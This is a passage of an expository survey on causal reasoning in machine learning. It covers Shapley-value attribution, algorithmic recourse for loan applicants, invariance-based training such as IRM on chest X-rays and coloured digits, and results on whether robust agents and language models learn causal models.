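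where v(T) is the expected output when only the features in T are known. The credits add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output.

A model can't run with inputs missing, so an explanation method has to fill in values for the absent features. Conditional filling draws them from people who share the known values, while interventional filling draws them from the whole population. In SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, credit was defined by conditional filling but computed with interventional filling as an easier approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that credit should have been defined by interventional filling in the first place.

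Their argument rests on an example with two features, which we can label salary and degree. A model outputs 1 for a high salary and 0 for a low one, and does not use whether the applicant has a degree. Half the people in the data have both a high salary and a degree, and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves a difference of ½ to divide between the two features.

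With conditional filling, the degree alone raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because everyone with a degree has a high salary. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole increase of ½. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ¼, so the degree gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. With interventional filling, the degree alone leaves the expected output at ½, so the degree gets nothing and salary gets ½.

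Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the copies that go into the model. An analyst can change the salary entry without changing anyone's salary, and the other entries stay as they were. This requires only the causal knowledge that the model's inputs cause its outputs.

Interventional filling also has a drawback, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes as an out-of-distribution problem. In the example, it runs the model on graduates with low salaries, although there are none in the data. A second model that used only the degree would give every real person the same output as the first, yet interventional filling would give all the credit to the degree. Conditional filling can't distinguish the two models. Some researchers still prefer conditional filling because they want to know what information reaches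 the output, including through other features. An auditor who suspects that a lender uses proxies for race might want race to receive credit even after the lender has deleted it from the inputs. But that credit would reflect a correlation and would not show that race had an effect.

Other versions do bring in the causal structure of the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) imagines actively setting a person's features, one after another, and letting the consequences follow. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues introduced in 2020, keep conditional filling but use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Here is how each method divides the ½ under two causal stories that fit the data equally well:

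| Method | Degrees raise salaries | Family background determines both |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | salary ¼, degree ¼ | salary ¼, degree ¼ |
| Interventional on the model's inputs | salary ½, degree 0 | salary ½, degree 0 |
| Causal | salary ¼, degree ¼ | salary ½, degree 0 |
| Asymmetric | salary 0, degree ½ | salary ¼, degree ¼ |

The model, the data and the applicant are the same throughout. If degrees raise salaries, the asymmetric method gives salary no credit, even though the model uses only salary. That could suit someone tracing an inequality to its origin, but it would mislead an engineer looking for a bug.

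The terminology makes these methods easy to confuse. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) calls the second method "marginal" and reserves "interventional" for the version that traces real-world consequences. It recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the interventional version for explaining the causal process behind the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks anyone who publishes Shapley values to name the version they used. Readers also need the graph for the methods in the last two rows of the table. None of these methods examines the model's internals, and explanations of those internals rest on further causal assumptions.

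### A loan, and the advice that follows from it

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a decision by finding the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse it. If x_F is the applicant's actual data and h is the model's decision, a counterfactual explanation is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_x\ \text{dist}(x,x_F)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x)\neq h(x_F)$$

This is a search over inputs without a structural causal model, so "counterfactual" has a weaker meaning here than in counterfactual fairness. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) uses the term in another sense, for backtracking counterfactuals, which explain a different outcome by different starting conditions.

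A counterfactual explanation correctly describes how the model would have decided with different inputs, but difficulties arise when a lender offers it as advice. Finding actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision is called algorithmic recourse, and Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that it needs a causal model.

In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least 225,000. The applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in savings, for a total of 200,000, which is 25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation would be that she needed a salary of 100,000 with the same savings, or savings of 30,000 with the same salary.

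Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U is whatever else affects a person's savings. We can follow the same three steps as in the car-insurance example:

1. Infer the noise. Her U is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
2. Change the salary to 85,000 and leave U alone.
3. Recompute. Her savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her total is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000.

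A raise of 10,000 is enough, less than half of what the counterfactual explanation implied. But if the assumed link between salary and savings is false, her savings stay at 25,000, her total reaches only 210,000, which is 15,000 short, and the lender refuses her again.

More generally, if each extra unit of salary adds b to her savings, she needs a raise of 25,000 / (1 + 5b). That is 10,000 for b = 0.3 and about 16,700 for b = 0.1. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and b is −0.1, she needs 50,000. Reading the counterfactual explanation as advice implicitly assumes that b = 0, which is also a causal assumption. Karimi and colleagues make this point about earlier recourse methods, which assume either that features don't affect one another or that people can hold the rest of their lives fixed without effort.

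The lender probably estimated b from its records, where confounding is a risk. If prudent people tend both to earn more and to save more, a regression could estimate b at 0.3 even if a raise would add nothing to anyone's savings. The applicant may know better than the lender what she would do with a raise, but she can correct the lender's figure only if it tells her that its advice assumes she will save 30% of the raise, rather than just telling her to aim for 85,000.

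Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation works in general only if those features affect none of the others. The advice to raise savings to 30,000 meets this condition, because savings don't affect salary in the graph. They also compared counterfactual explanations with their own method on data about German borrowers. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years, whereas their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less. Across 50 rejected applicants, acting on counterfactual explanations took 39% more effort on average under one type of model and 65% more under another. They used their own measure of effort and predicted the consequences from linear equations fitted to the data, so these differences are real only if the equations describe the actual causal relationships.

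### Recourse when the causal model is uncertain

Nobody can be sure of such equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, guaranteeing recourse is in general impossible without knowing the true equations, however much data one has. Randomised experiments don't remove the problem, because two models can give the same predictions for every experiment but different ones for an individual, as in the admissions example with scores and lots.

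Knowing only the average effect leaves even more uncertainty about an individual applicant. Suppose an experiment shows that raises increase savings by 0.3 per unit on average. Everyone might save 30% of a raise, or 30% of people might save all of it and the rest nothing. In the second case, the lender would refuse 70% of applicants like ours who reached 85,000.

Karimi and colleagues therefore propose two methods that replace the guarantee with a probability. The first assumes additive Gaussian noise, averages over many equations that fit the data, and recommends an action only if the expected score clears the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action among people who resemble the applicant in every feature that the action can't influence. Both methods assume that the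 graph is correct and that there are no hidden confounders.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement of a single known causal graph. In its illustration, a mortgage applicant's data fit two graphs equally well, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one that sets both savings and debt works under both. The method looks for the easiest action that succeeds under every graph in a Markov equivalence class, or under a chosen share of them.

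Relaxing the requirement gives more people advice, but the advice can be much worse. In simulations with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, Li and colleagues obtained these results for 1,000 applicants:

| Required success | Received advice | Would succeed under the true model | Would act in vain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 | 90 |
| 80% of the graphs | 436 | 184 | 252 |

All 436 recommendations in the second row passed when rechecked against the fitted models. The 80% rule allows an action to fail under four graphs, and the true graph can be one of them. With only three variables, success rates were 99% under the strict rule and 95% under the relaxed one, so how much the success rate drops under the relaxed rule depends on the number of graphs considered.

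How many people can get advice also depends on what they can change. In a loan simulation with four candidate graphs, the strict method found advice for 94% of applicants when they could change their savings directly and for 20% when they could not. Li and colleagues recommend that any advice state the graphs under which it would fail. Their tests start from the correct equivalence class and have no hidden confounders, so a real lender would face more uncertainty.

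### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

The applicant could also borrow 5,000 from her family. Her savings would reach 30,000 and the lender would approve the loan, but she would be no more likely to repay it. The graph in the loan example leaves out repayment, so it can't show whether a change makes her more likely to repay or only gets the loan approved.

König and colleagues give a similar example from hiring. A model predicts programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Skill leads to activity, so a candidate who adds trivial contributions changes the prediction but not the skill, whereas a degree or work experience can change both. They add the true outcome Y to the graph and look for the cheapest action a that makes a good outcome sufficiently likely:

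$$\Pr(Y_{\text{after}}=1\mid do(a),x)\ge\gamma$$

In simulations that assumed correct causal knowledge, counterfactual explanations and the earlier form of causal recourse improved almost nobody's true outcome where gaming was easy. The new method did improve outcomes, but it required more effort. People who followed its advice were also much more likely to get favorable predictions from other models trained on the same data, which matters because lenders and employers regularly replace their models.

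König and colleagues argue that if an organisation promises to honour advice on how to game its model, it commits to misclassifying people. If it makes no such promise, applicants may follow the advice and still be rejected. They acknowledge that advice on improvement is a poor basis for contesting a decision. For example, if a model keeps someone out of an event because it associates their country of origin with Covid, recommending a vaccination hides the reason they might want to challenge.

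Advice to rejected applicants can also stop working after many of them follow it and the organisation retrains its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no hidden confounders, this can happen for only two reasons. One is that the advice is to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, which stops predicting skill once enough people inflate it. The other is that the decision or the advice depends on such an effect, even if the recommended action improves the outcome itself.

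Their example of the second problem is easy to check by hand. Half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified, so a firm that invites anyone with at least an even chance of being qualified invites every graduate. It rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree. But their inactivity was a sign of low autonomy, and only 18% of them would be qualified even with the degree. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the retraining data, the share of all graduates who are qualified falls to 43%. The new model then rejects every graduate, including those who never needed advice.

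König and colleagues also ran simulations in which a third of the retraining data came from people who had followed advice. In one based on college grades, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% after retraining if the advice had come from counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse. With improvement-focused advice, acceptance rates did not change in any setting. The simulations made effects easier to change than causes, so they show how badly standard advice can fail but give little evidence of how often it does. Still, they show that the earlier causal approach can fail even with a correct graph of the features if that graph leaves out the outcome.

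Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the model and the advice together. They look for a stable model, meaning one that retraining would reproduce after people had followed its advice. They tested the method on semi-synthetic loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The more strongly people responded to advice, the further an ordinary model fell behind the stable one in predicting their outcomes. Their proof that the method reaches a stable model covers only very small responses, although one of their two procedures made steady progress towards one when responses were much larger. They assume that the causal graph is known and its effects are linear, and they leave uncertainty about the graph to future work.

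## The case for leaving the causal model implicit and training for invariance

A lender can at least list the variables for its graph, such as salary, savings and debt, but someone who trains a model to read chest X-rays starts from pixels and has no such list. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were counted as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

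Each network's score is the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for over 99.9% of images from both.

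To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the systems. When the two systems had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on them and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two systems and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the data there contain only 39 pneumonia cases, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

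Some images showed a metal marker that technicians place on the patient, and its style identified the hospital. Cropping out the marker would not have hidden the hospital, because in NIH images about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

### What stays the same when the setting changes

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask what causal graph could govern hundreds of thousands of correlated pixels. The causal relations are between the objects in the image, which nobody has recorded as variables. But the data may still contain usable evidence of these relations, because they tend to stay the same across settings while spurious ones change. For example, infected lungs look much alike in New York and Indiana, but the link between a hospital's image style and pneumonia does not carry over.

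Proponents of invariance training also argue that invariance can capture causal knowledge that a graph expresses badly. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, holds in every laboratory, but it is hard to say which of pressure, volume and temperature causes which. On this view, machine learning researchers are mistaken in their common practice of pooling and shuffling data from different sources, because it discards the record of what changed between sources.

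### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed the idea for measured variables. They assume that an outcome depends on its direct causes through the same equation, with the same noise distribution, in every environment, while anything else may change.

Suppose two hospitals record patients' exposure to a germ (X₁), the severity of their infection (Y) and a laboratory reading (X₂), all relative to the average. The true equations, which the analyst does not know, are

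$$Y = X_1 + N, \qquad X_2 = Y + M$$

N is noise with variance 1 in both hospitals. Exposure has variance 1 in hospital 1 and 4 in hospital 2, and the laboratory noise M has variance 1 and 5. The method has four steps:

1. List every subset of the candidate causes, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, regress severity on it in each hospital.
3. Discard the subset if the coefficients or the leftover variance differ between hospitals by more than chance would explain.
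4. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

| Predictors | Coefficients, hospital 1 | Coefficients, hospital 2 | Leftover variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | Discard |
| Exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Keep |
| Laboratory reading | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 and 2.5 | Discard |
| Both | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.50 and 0.83 | Discard |

Only exposure remains, although using both predictors gives smaller errors in both hospitals. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a yes-or-no outcome, in which the more accurate model is again the unstable one.

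If each test wrongly discards a subset with probability at most α, the method reports only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the true set of causes survives with at least that probability, and when it does, step 4 can't report anything outside it. The analyst doesn't have to know what differed between the hospitals. If only the laboratory noise had differed, the variance of severity would have been 2 in both, the empty subset would have survived too, and the method would have reported nothing. With a single environment, the method always reports nothing.

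The guarantee holds only if the change of environment does not act directly on the outcome and, in the basic version, no hidden confounder affects the outcome. The method also tests every subset of the candidate causes, which means over a million subsets for 20 candidates. Its input variables must already be meaningful.

### Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a version for raw inputs, in which a network constructs the features itself. Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an input into features, w the classifier on top of it, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

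$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

In words, it looks for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Solving this exactly means running one optimisation inside another, so in practice they replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

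Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a number fixed at 1 that multiplies its output. The gradient shows whether scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in environment e, that is, whether the model is under- or overconfident there. The weight λ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested training for invariance on pictures of handwritten digits. Digits 0–4 got one label and digits 5–9 the other, and a random quarter of the labels were then switched, so shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. Each digit was coloured red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

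The penalty works on this task because only shape supports the same level of confidence in both environments. The correct log-odds for colour are ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 in the first environment and ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20 in the second. For shape, they are ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10 in both, so the penalty can be zero.

| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
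| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 in the test. The method is attractive because nobody had to specify that colour was the problem. However, the task favours IRM because it has one obvious spurious feature, whose correlation with the label clearly differs in strength between the two training environments.

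### Naming the groups or editing the examples

Other implicit methods require the developer to say more. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R^g(\theta)$$

Suppose 95% of a collection's cow pictures show grass and 5% show sand. A model that recognises cows by the grass is right about 95% of them but wrong about every cow on sand. If the developer treats cows on sand as a separate group, the model scores zero on that group.

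Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method fails when applied naively to large networks. These networks can fit every training example, so the worst group's training loss vanishes along with the average loss, and the errors appear only on new data. Combining the method with a stronger penalty on large weights or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

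The causal assumption is in the choice of groups. A developer who groups pictures by background has already decided that background should not matter. The method also assumes that new settings will mix the same groups in different proportions. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical assumptions, a solution to this kind of worst-case problem also satisfies the conditions for minimising some weighted average of the training losses. They conclude that such a solution protects against settings between those in training, but not beyond them.

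Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training examples. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applies it to a task in which a model classifies whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. A model given only the hypotheses got 69% right, so their wording often indicated the correct label. The paper added versions of the examples in which either the premise or the hypothesis had been revised to change the correct label, so the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. The hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell to 44% when it was retrained on the combined data.

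For models that read both sentences, the results were:

| Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on revised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |
| 8,300 pairs, original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |

On revised pairs, a model trained on the small mixed collection did better than one trained on a collection sixty times larger. The comparison is somewhat favorable to the first model, because its training data included the same kind of revision as the test. It also did much worse than the second model on the original pairs.

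Here the causal knowledge comes from the editors, who must change what determines the answer and nothing else. Other augmentations, including name swaps, change something that should not matter and keep the answer the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* that a few hundred pairs of pictures with the background replaced can significantly improve performance in new settings, whereas pairs made by cropping, scaling or flipping do not help. To make the right pairs, someone has to know beforehand that the background is the problem.

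### Stable everywhere and still spurious

IRM doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it does need environments in which the correlations with those features differ. Zech and colleagues mention a correlation that might not differ. A network could learn that X-rays from portable scanners are more likely to show pneumonia, and this could be true at every hospital.

Suppose hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to move and fixed scanners for everyone else. Suppose also that 40% of the patients too ill to move have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others.

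| | Portable scanner | With pneumonia | Fixed scanner | With pneumonia | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 80 (10%) | 16% |
| Hospital 2 | 600 | 240 (40%) | 400 | 40 (10%) | 28% |

The two hospitals have very different patients, but scanner type predicts pneumonia in exactly the same way in both, so IRM's invariance criterion would not rule it out. If scanner type were the only candidate cause, invariant causal prediction would even report it as a direct cause of pneumonia. The method's guarantee does not apply here because the severity of the patient's illness is a hidden confounder.

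A third hospital starts using portable scanners for all of its 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are very ill. A model that relies on the scanner predicts 400 cases, but there are only 160. Training on a hundred more hospitals with the usual routine would not have prevented this error, but training on one that assigned scanners at random could have. To know that the training data lacked such a hospital, someone would have had to think about why patients get portable scans. A causal graph records this kind of reasoning.

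Even splitting one dataset into environments takes some causal knowledge. A random split produces two samples from the same distribution, so nothing shifts between them. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable relation the method is meant to find. Peters and colleagues show that the split is safe if the variable is not an effect of the outcome, for instance because it comes earlier in time.

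Some related methods train a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in every environment. Zhang and colleagues derive this approach from a model in which the factors that determine the label are equally common everywhere. If 34% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 1% at another, features that track the disease must be distributed differently, and forcing them to match would remove evidence of pneumonia. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, even a perfectly invariant model is sure to do well in a new setting only if the training data included every value of the label-determining factors that occurs there.

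### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied when IRM finds the predictor that makes the best use of the stable features and ignores the rest. In their model, each input mixes stable features with environmental ones, whose relation to the label varies across environments. In the linear case, IRM succeeds only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

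A small example with two equally noisy environmental features shows why. Among patients with pneumonia, the first feature averages 3 in hospital 1 and 1 in hospital 2, while the second averages 1 and then 3. Among patients without pneumonia, the averages are the same but negative. Each feature shifts between hospitals, but their sum averages 4 for patients with pneumonia and −4 for the others in both hospitals. A model that uses this sum along with the stable features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the ideal predictor, so IRM selects it. If a third hospital had averages of 2 and 4 among patients with pneumonia, the sum would average 6 there, and neither it nor any other combination of the two features would be stable across all three hospitals.

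In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and incurs almost no penalty. In a test environment far enough from the training environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the environmental correlations reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. Training environments that covered the whole range of possibilities would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues would then expect ordinary training to do just as well. The same results apply to several alternatives to IRM.

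Learning the underlying factors from unlabelled data would remove the need for environments, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data. Such learning aims for a disentangled representation, in which, for example, one number encodes object size and another encodes brightness.

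The idea is easiest to see with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow a standard normal distribution. Define

$$u=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These two mixtures are also independent and standard normal, and they carry the same information as size and brightness. Any set of images generated from size and brightness could equally have come from u and v, so no one can tell from the images which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density. Causal graphs that fit the same data pose the same problem, but here the variables are in doubt too.

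Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. They allow that real data may still have structure that a suitable method could exploit, and they ask researchers to state which structure they are relying on.

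### The defenders' reply

Arjovsky and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their theorem for the linear case requires many environments, a requirement they call pessimistic, and they could not prove a nonlinear version. They say two environments are often enough in practice, and suspect that in such problems only the causal features can match across both. The coloured digits fit this claim, but they also fit Rosenfeld and colleagues' rule, because they have two environments and one spurious feature. Chest X-rays are a harder case, since signs of the hospital are spread across most of the image and a study may have data from only a few hospitals.

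The nonlinear result proves that a bad predictor can score almost perfectly on IRM's objective, but it doesn't prove that training will find that predictor, so it is less damaging than it first appears. Whether these methods beat ordinary training on realistic benchmarks is a separate, empirical question.

Defenders can also argue that the implicit approach requires researchers to specify little in advance. Invariant causal prediction needs neither a graph nor an account of what changed between environments, and when the data are uninformative it usually returns no causal predictors. Researchers who start from a wrong graph get no such warning. IRM also lacks this safeguard because it always returns a predictor.

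Work on X-rays offers some encouraging evidence too. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trains a classifier to be invariant to whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The classifier did better on data from other hospitals than a standard model and earlier methods for handling confounding. But its designers first had to identify the direction of the X-rays as a confounder, so part of their causal model was explicit.

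Kook and colleagues later extended invariant causal prediction to categorical, count and survival-time data, and applied it to the survival of critically ill patients. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to unlabeled data. Methods of this type require a record of each training example's environment. This is a practical problem with foundation models, because a shuffled collection of web text no longer contains that information unless the developers kept it.

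Editing the examples avoids this requirement. Binkyte and colleagues describe one version for foundation models, entity substitution, which replaces the names of people or organisations in a text so that a model cannot rely on its associations with them. The developer still has to decide when a name is a distraction and when the answer depends on it, as in a question about a company's debts.

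## The case that broad training makes stated assumptions unnecessary

Most developers of foundation models neither draw a causal graph nor sort their data into environments. They train on as much varied data as they can get and expect the model to learn when a name, a hospital or a background matters. One argument for this is Rosenfeld and colleagues' remark that ordinary training should match invariant training once the environments cover every possibility. The strongest argument is a proof that any agent able to cope with enough changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what.

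### What good decisions reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff. Their theorem has four conditions:

- A causal graph with no missing common causes describes the environment. The agent doesn't have to know the graph or observe every variable in it.
- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
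- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single decision is best everywhere.
- The agent makes the best decision after any intervention that changes variables without reference to the others, and after any random mixture of such interventions. It knows which intervention has taken place.

Under these conditions, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where changing a variable alters the spread of the payoff but never its average.

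An invented example shows how the proof works. A doctor gives an antibiotic either to everyone on a ward or to no one. Treatment is worth +3 for an infected patient and −1 for an uninfected one, so treating the ward does more good than harm if more than 25% of the patients are infected. We know these values and want to learn from the doctor's decisions whether exposure to a germ causes infection.

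1. Describe a ward where someone has exposed a share q of the patients to the germ and made sure that the rest are uninfected. As q rises, the doctor starts treating at q = 0.5. The infection rate at that point must be 25%, so half of the exposed patients become infected.
2. Describe a ward where someone has shielded a share q from the germ and infected the rest. As q rises, the doctor stops treating at q = 5/6. The deliberately infected sixth accounts for 16.7 of the 25 percentage points. The shielded patients account for the other 8.3, so 10% of them are infected.
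3. Compare the two rates. They would be equal if exposure and infection merely occurred together, so exposure causes infection.
4. Move one step up the graph. If the doctor's decisions about ordinary wards imply a 22% infection rate, then 30% of ordinary patients are exposed, because 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

Real agents are rarely perfect. If the doctor's decisions can fall short of the best by up to 0.1 per patient, the switch in the first step could come anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55. We would then know only that the infection rate among exposed patients is between 45% and 56%. Richens and Everitt prove that such errors grow in proportion to the shortfall when it is small, and that the reconstructed graph may omit weak arrows.

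They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after every such intervention, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. Training that rewards success in many settings therefore rewards learning a causal model, which could help the agent with tasks it wasn't trained to do.

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policy is what Richens and Everitt call "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Anyone with the full set of the agent's decisions could answer every question about interventions that they could answer with the causal model. A lookup table of correct decisions would meet this definition, so the theorem doesn't establish that a network stores anything resembling a graph or uses one to decide.

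### Agents that act and pursue goals

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from a different ability, which is reaching many goals in one environment. The agent can observe the whole state of this environment, and each action a leads from state s to state s′ with a fixed probability P. Goals have up to n stages, and the agent reaches each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate of each P, written P̂, with

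$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition happens half the time, an agent that does at least half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 stages must encode that probability to within 10 percentage points. In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of incompatible goals, and each choice indicates which goal it is more likely to reach. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals.

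An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. The transition probabilities also don't determine the causal direction between two variables in the same state. An agent could reach every goal in a lender's world without encoding whether salary affects savings or savings affect salary. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Skill at many tasks is therefore weaker evidence than it might appear that a model has the knowledge needed for robustness.

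### What the theorems leave open

These results hold only under certain conditions, and they give no reason to think that a particular model meets them. Checking would be hard because an auditor would need to know the best decision after every intervention. Finding that out usually takes either an experiment for each intervention or the causal model that broad training was supposed to make unnecessary. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't determine which part.

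The theorem also counts against broad training in one respect. If an agent needs the causal model to cope with every intervention, then no amount of data that leaves that model undetermined can train it to do so. Richens and Everitt make this point themselves. This is why training on data from more hospitals with the usual routine would not have solved the portable-scanner problem.

Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract an explicit causal model from a capable agent. They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Their procedure needs a list of the variables, the exact payoff function and the agent's decisions after many interventions. A language model doesn't come with the first two. The theorem also provides no way to correct a wrong arrow in the model. Even a perfect causal model of admissions would not settle whether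 choice of department justifies a gap between men and women, so someone would still have to state that judgement.

### Reading about causes instead of observing them

Language models may be able to learn about causes without experiments. In general, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem. In *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) point out that text offers a "loop hole" because it can contain the missing causal assumptions. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, and a table of these two figures can't show why. But a model trained on articles may have learned from them that wealth increases both. Researchers would take much of what they put in a causal graph from the same literature.

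In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models that answer causal questions correctly are recalling the answers rather than inferring them. They define a "meta" structural causal model as one whose observable data contain the answers to questions about interventions in another model. An encyclopedia article on altitude and temperature is an example of such data. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the answer was in its training data and repeating it minimises the training error.

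The evidence from Zečević and colleagues is now old. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, while GPT-4 correctly answered all 20, possibly because it had trained on them. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that proving their conjecture would require tracing the causal facts in the training data and showing that they were the best answers for the training objective, which they consider arguably infeasible.

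For many purposes, recall is good enough. Willig and colleagues suggest that the difference between knowing and understanding a causal relation doesn't matter when a task requires no generalisation. A model that recalls that salary affects savings can draw the correct arrow in the causal graph for the loan example. But no book records how much of a raise this applicant would save, or why women at one university avoid department A. Text also contains false causal claims, which a model can learn just as easily. A model that can only recall would fail on systems nobody has written about, so researchers can test the conjecture by inventing such systems.

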